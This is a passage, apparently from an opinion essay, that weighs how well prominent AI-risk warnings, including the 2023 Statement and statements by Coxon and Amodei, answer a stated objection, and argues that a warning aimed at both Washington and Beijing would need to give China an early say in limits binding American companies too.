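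Few of the prominent warnings come close to answering this objection. The 2023 Statement offered neither evidence nor a remedy. Coxon gave up money to speak, but outsiders can't check what executives admit to him in private. Amodei did better in September, because he described a specific incident, put a date on his forecast and promised to give outsiders access. But his plan leaves authoritarian countries until last, and officials in Beijing could easily see that as a plan to stay ahead. A warning meant for both governments would have to offer China a say, from the start, in limits that apply equally to American companies.
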